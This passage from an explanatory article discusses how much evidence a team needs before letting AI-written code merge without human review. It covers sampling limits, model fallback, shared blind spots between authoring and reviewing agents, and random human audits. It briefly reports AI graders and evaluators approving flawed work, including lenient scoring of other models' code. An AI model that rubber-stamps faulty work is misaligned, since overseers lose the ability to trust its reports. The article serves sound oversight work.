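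Doing 300 reviews at 40 minutes each takes 200 hours. If the billing team reads all eight of its lowest-risk changes every day before it starts letting any merge without a human reader, it needs about 38 working days to reach 300 and has to start fewer runs in the meantime. If it merges them first and uses its three spare reviews a day to check a sample, it needs 100 working days.

The same calculation helps in judging a claim such as "100% of the issues". If 300 simple changes contained only six faults and the reviewer caught them all, it could still miss up to 39% of such faults. With 60 faults, all caught, the limit would be about 5%. Low-risk files tend to contain few faults, so a perfect record on them may be weak evidence that the reviewer is reliable, even if the files are safe to merge.

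Anthropic has reported a much larger clean record, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). Its engineers merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks to make claude.ai faster, and said that none caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such failures at 0.1%. But people approved every change and put the risky ones behind flags, so we can't tell from this record what would have happened without human review. The record also leaves out small defects that never became incidents.

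### A new model or a different mix of work

The results of the 300 checks apply only to the agents and reviewer in use at the time. A new version of the agent may make fewer mistakes but also different ones, which the team has no evidence that the reviewer can catch. A new reviewer may miss problems that the old one reported. The team can rerun its evaluation set within hours, but it also needs a new random sample to learn how well the new combination of agent and reviewer does on current work.

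The model behind an automated reviewer can change without anyone deciding to replace it. When Cloudflare's usual model is unavailable, its system automatically switches to another, for example from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6. This keeps engineers from waiting and is probably harmless if the reviewer only comments. A team that has tested only one model should hold changes for a person to review when another model takes over.

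A different mix of work can weaken the evidence too. Suppose 270 of the 300 clean changes were documentation and only 30 were product code. The limit is 1% for the whole sample but 9.5% for product code alone. If product code later makes up half of 50 daily merges, more than two defective changes could get through every day. The team therefore has to count its checks separately for each kind of change.

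### When the reviewer has the author's blind spots

With Claude Ship, Claude can write a change, repair it, review it and approve it. If the model doesn't know that a renewal date depends on the customer's time zone, all four steps can go wrong in the same way. The billing team has already had this problem with its chatbot, which calculated some dates in UTC, and the grading agent marked those answers as correct.

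In the Bun port, at least 19 faults got past both the reviewing agents and the tests, most of them in code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. That pattern would fit a blind spot shared by the agents, but the faults may also just be hard to see. There is no way to tell without a review of the same code by a different model or by people.

Engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't count the faults a reviewer misses because of a blind spot. Voting doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because the agents may all make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each recognise a real fault 80% of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and two votes are enough to confirm a fault, they confirm about 90% of the real faults and 10% of the false ones. If they all make the same mistakes,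 the rates stay at 80% and 20%.

Using a different model for review helps if it has different weaknesses. Suppose each model has a blind spot that covers 20 of every 100 faults and catches 90% of the others, and two models share half of their blind spots:

| Review | Faults missed out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 28 |
| The same reviewer twice | 21 |
| Two reviewers using different models | 13 |

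These numbers are invented, but they show why a second reading by the same model soon stops helping. A different model isn't automatically stricter, since Anthropic found that its evaluators were also generous towards code from other models. The billing team can measure the benefit of using a second model by running both on its evaluation set and counting the faults that only one catches.

A fresh context helps for the same reason that Anthropic's evaluator worked better without the generator's reasoning. But the reviewer has the same training as the author, and it can't apply the company's rules unless someone writes them down. On the Claude Code team, code owners use a file called REVIEW.md to tell the reviewer what matters in their part of the code. For the billing service, Tom would write that today's date must come from the customer's time zone.

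The result of an executable test doesn't depend on whether a model finds the code convincing. Tom's test for a New York customer who renews at 8 p.m. fails if the code returns March 1. The expected date has to come from a person, a contract or the old system, because an agent that misunderstands the rule may write the same mistake into the test.

These measures reduce the number of missed faults, but the team still needs people to estimate how many remain. Lena uses the three spare reviews to check changes that a script picks at random from those merged without human review. She reads each change before reading the automated reviewer's comments. If she finds a defect that could have affected a customer, the team reverts the change, adds it to the evaluation set and returns to human review for that kind of change until the team has a new clean sample.
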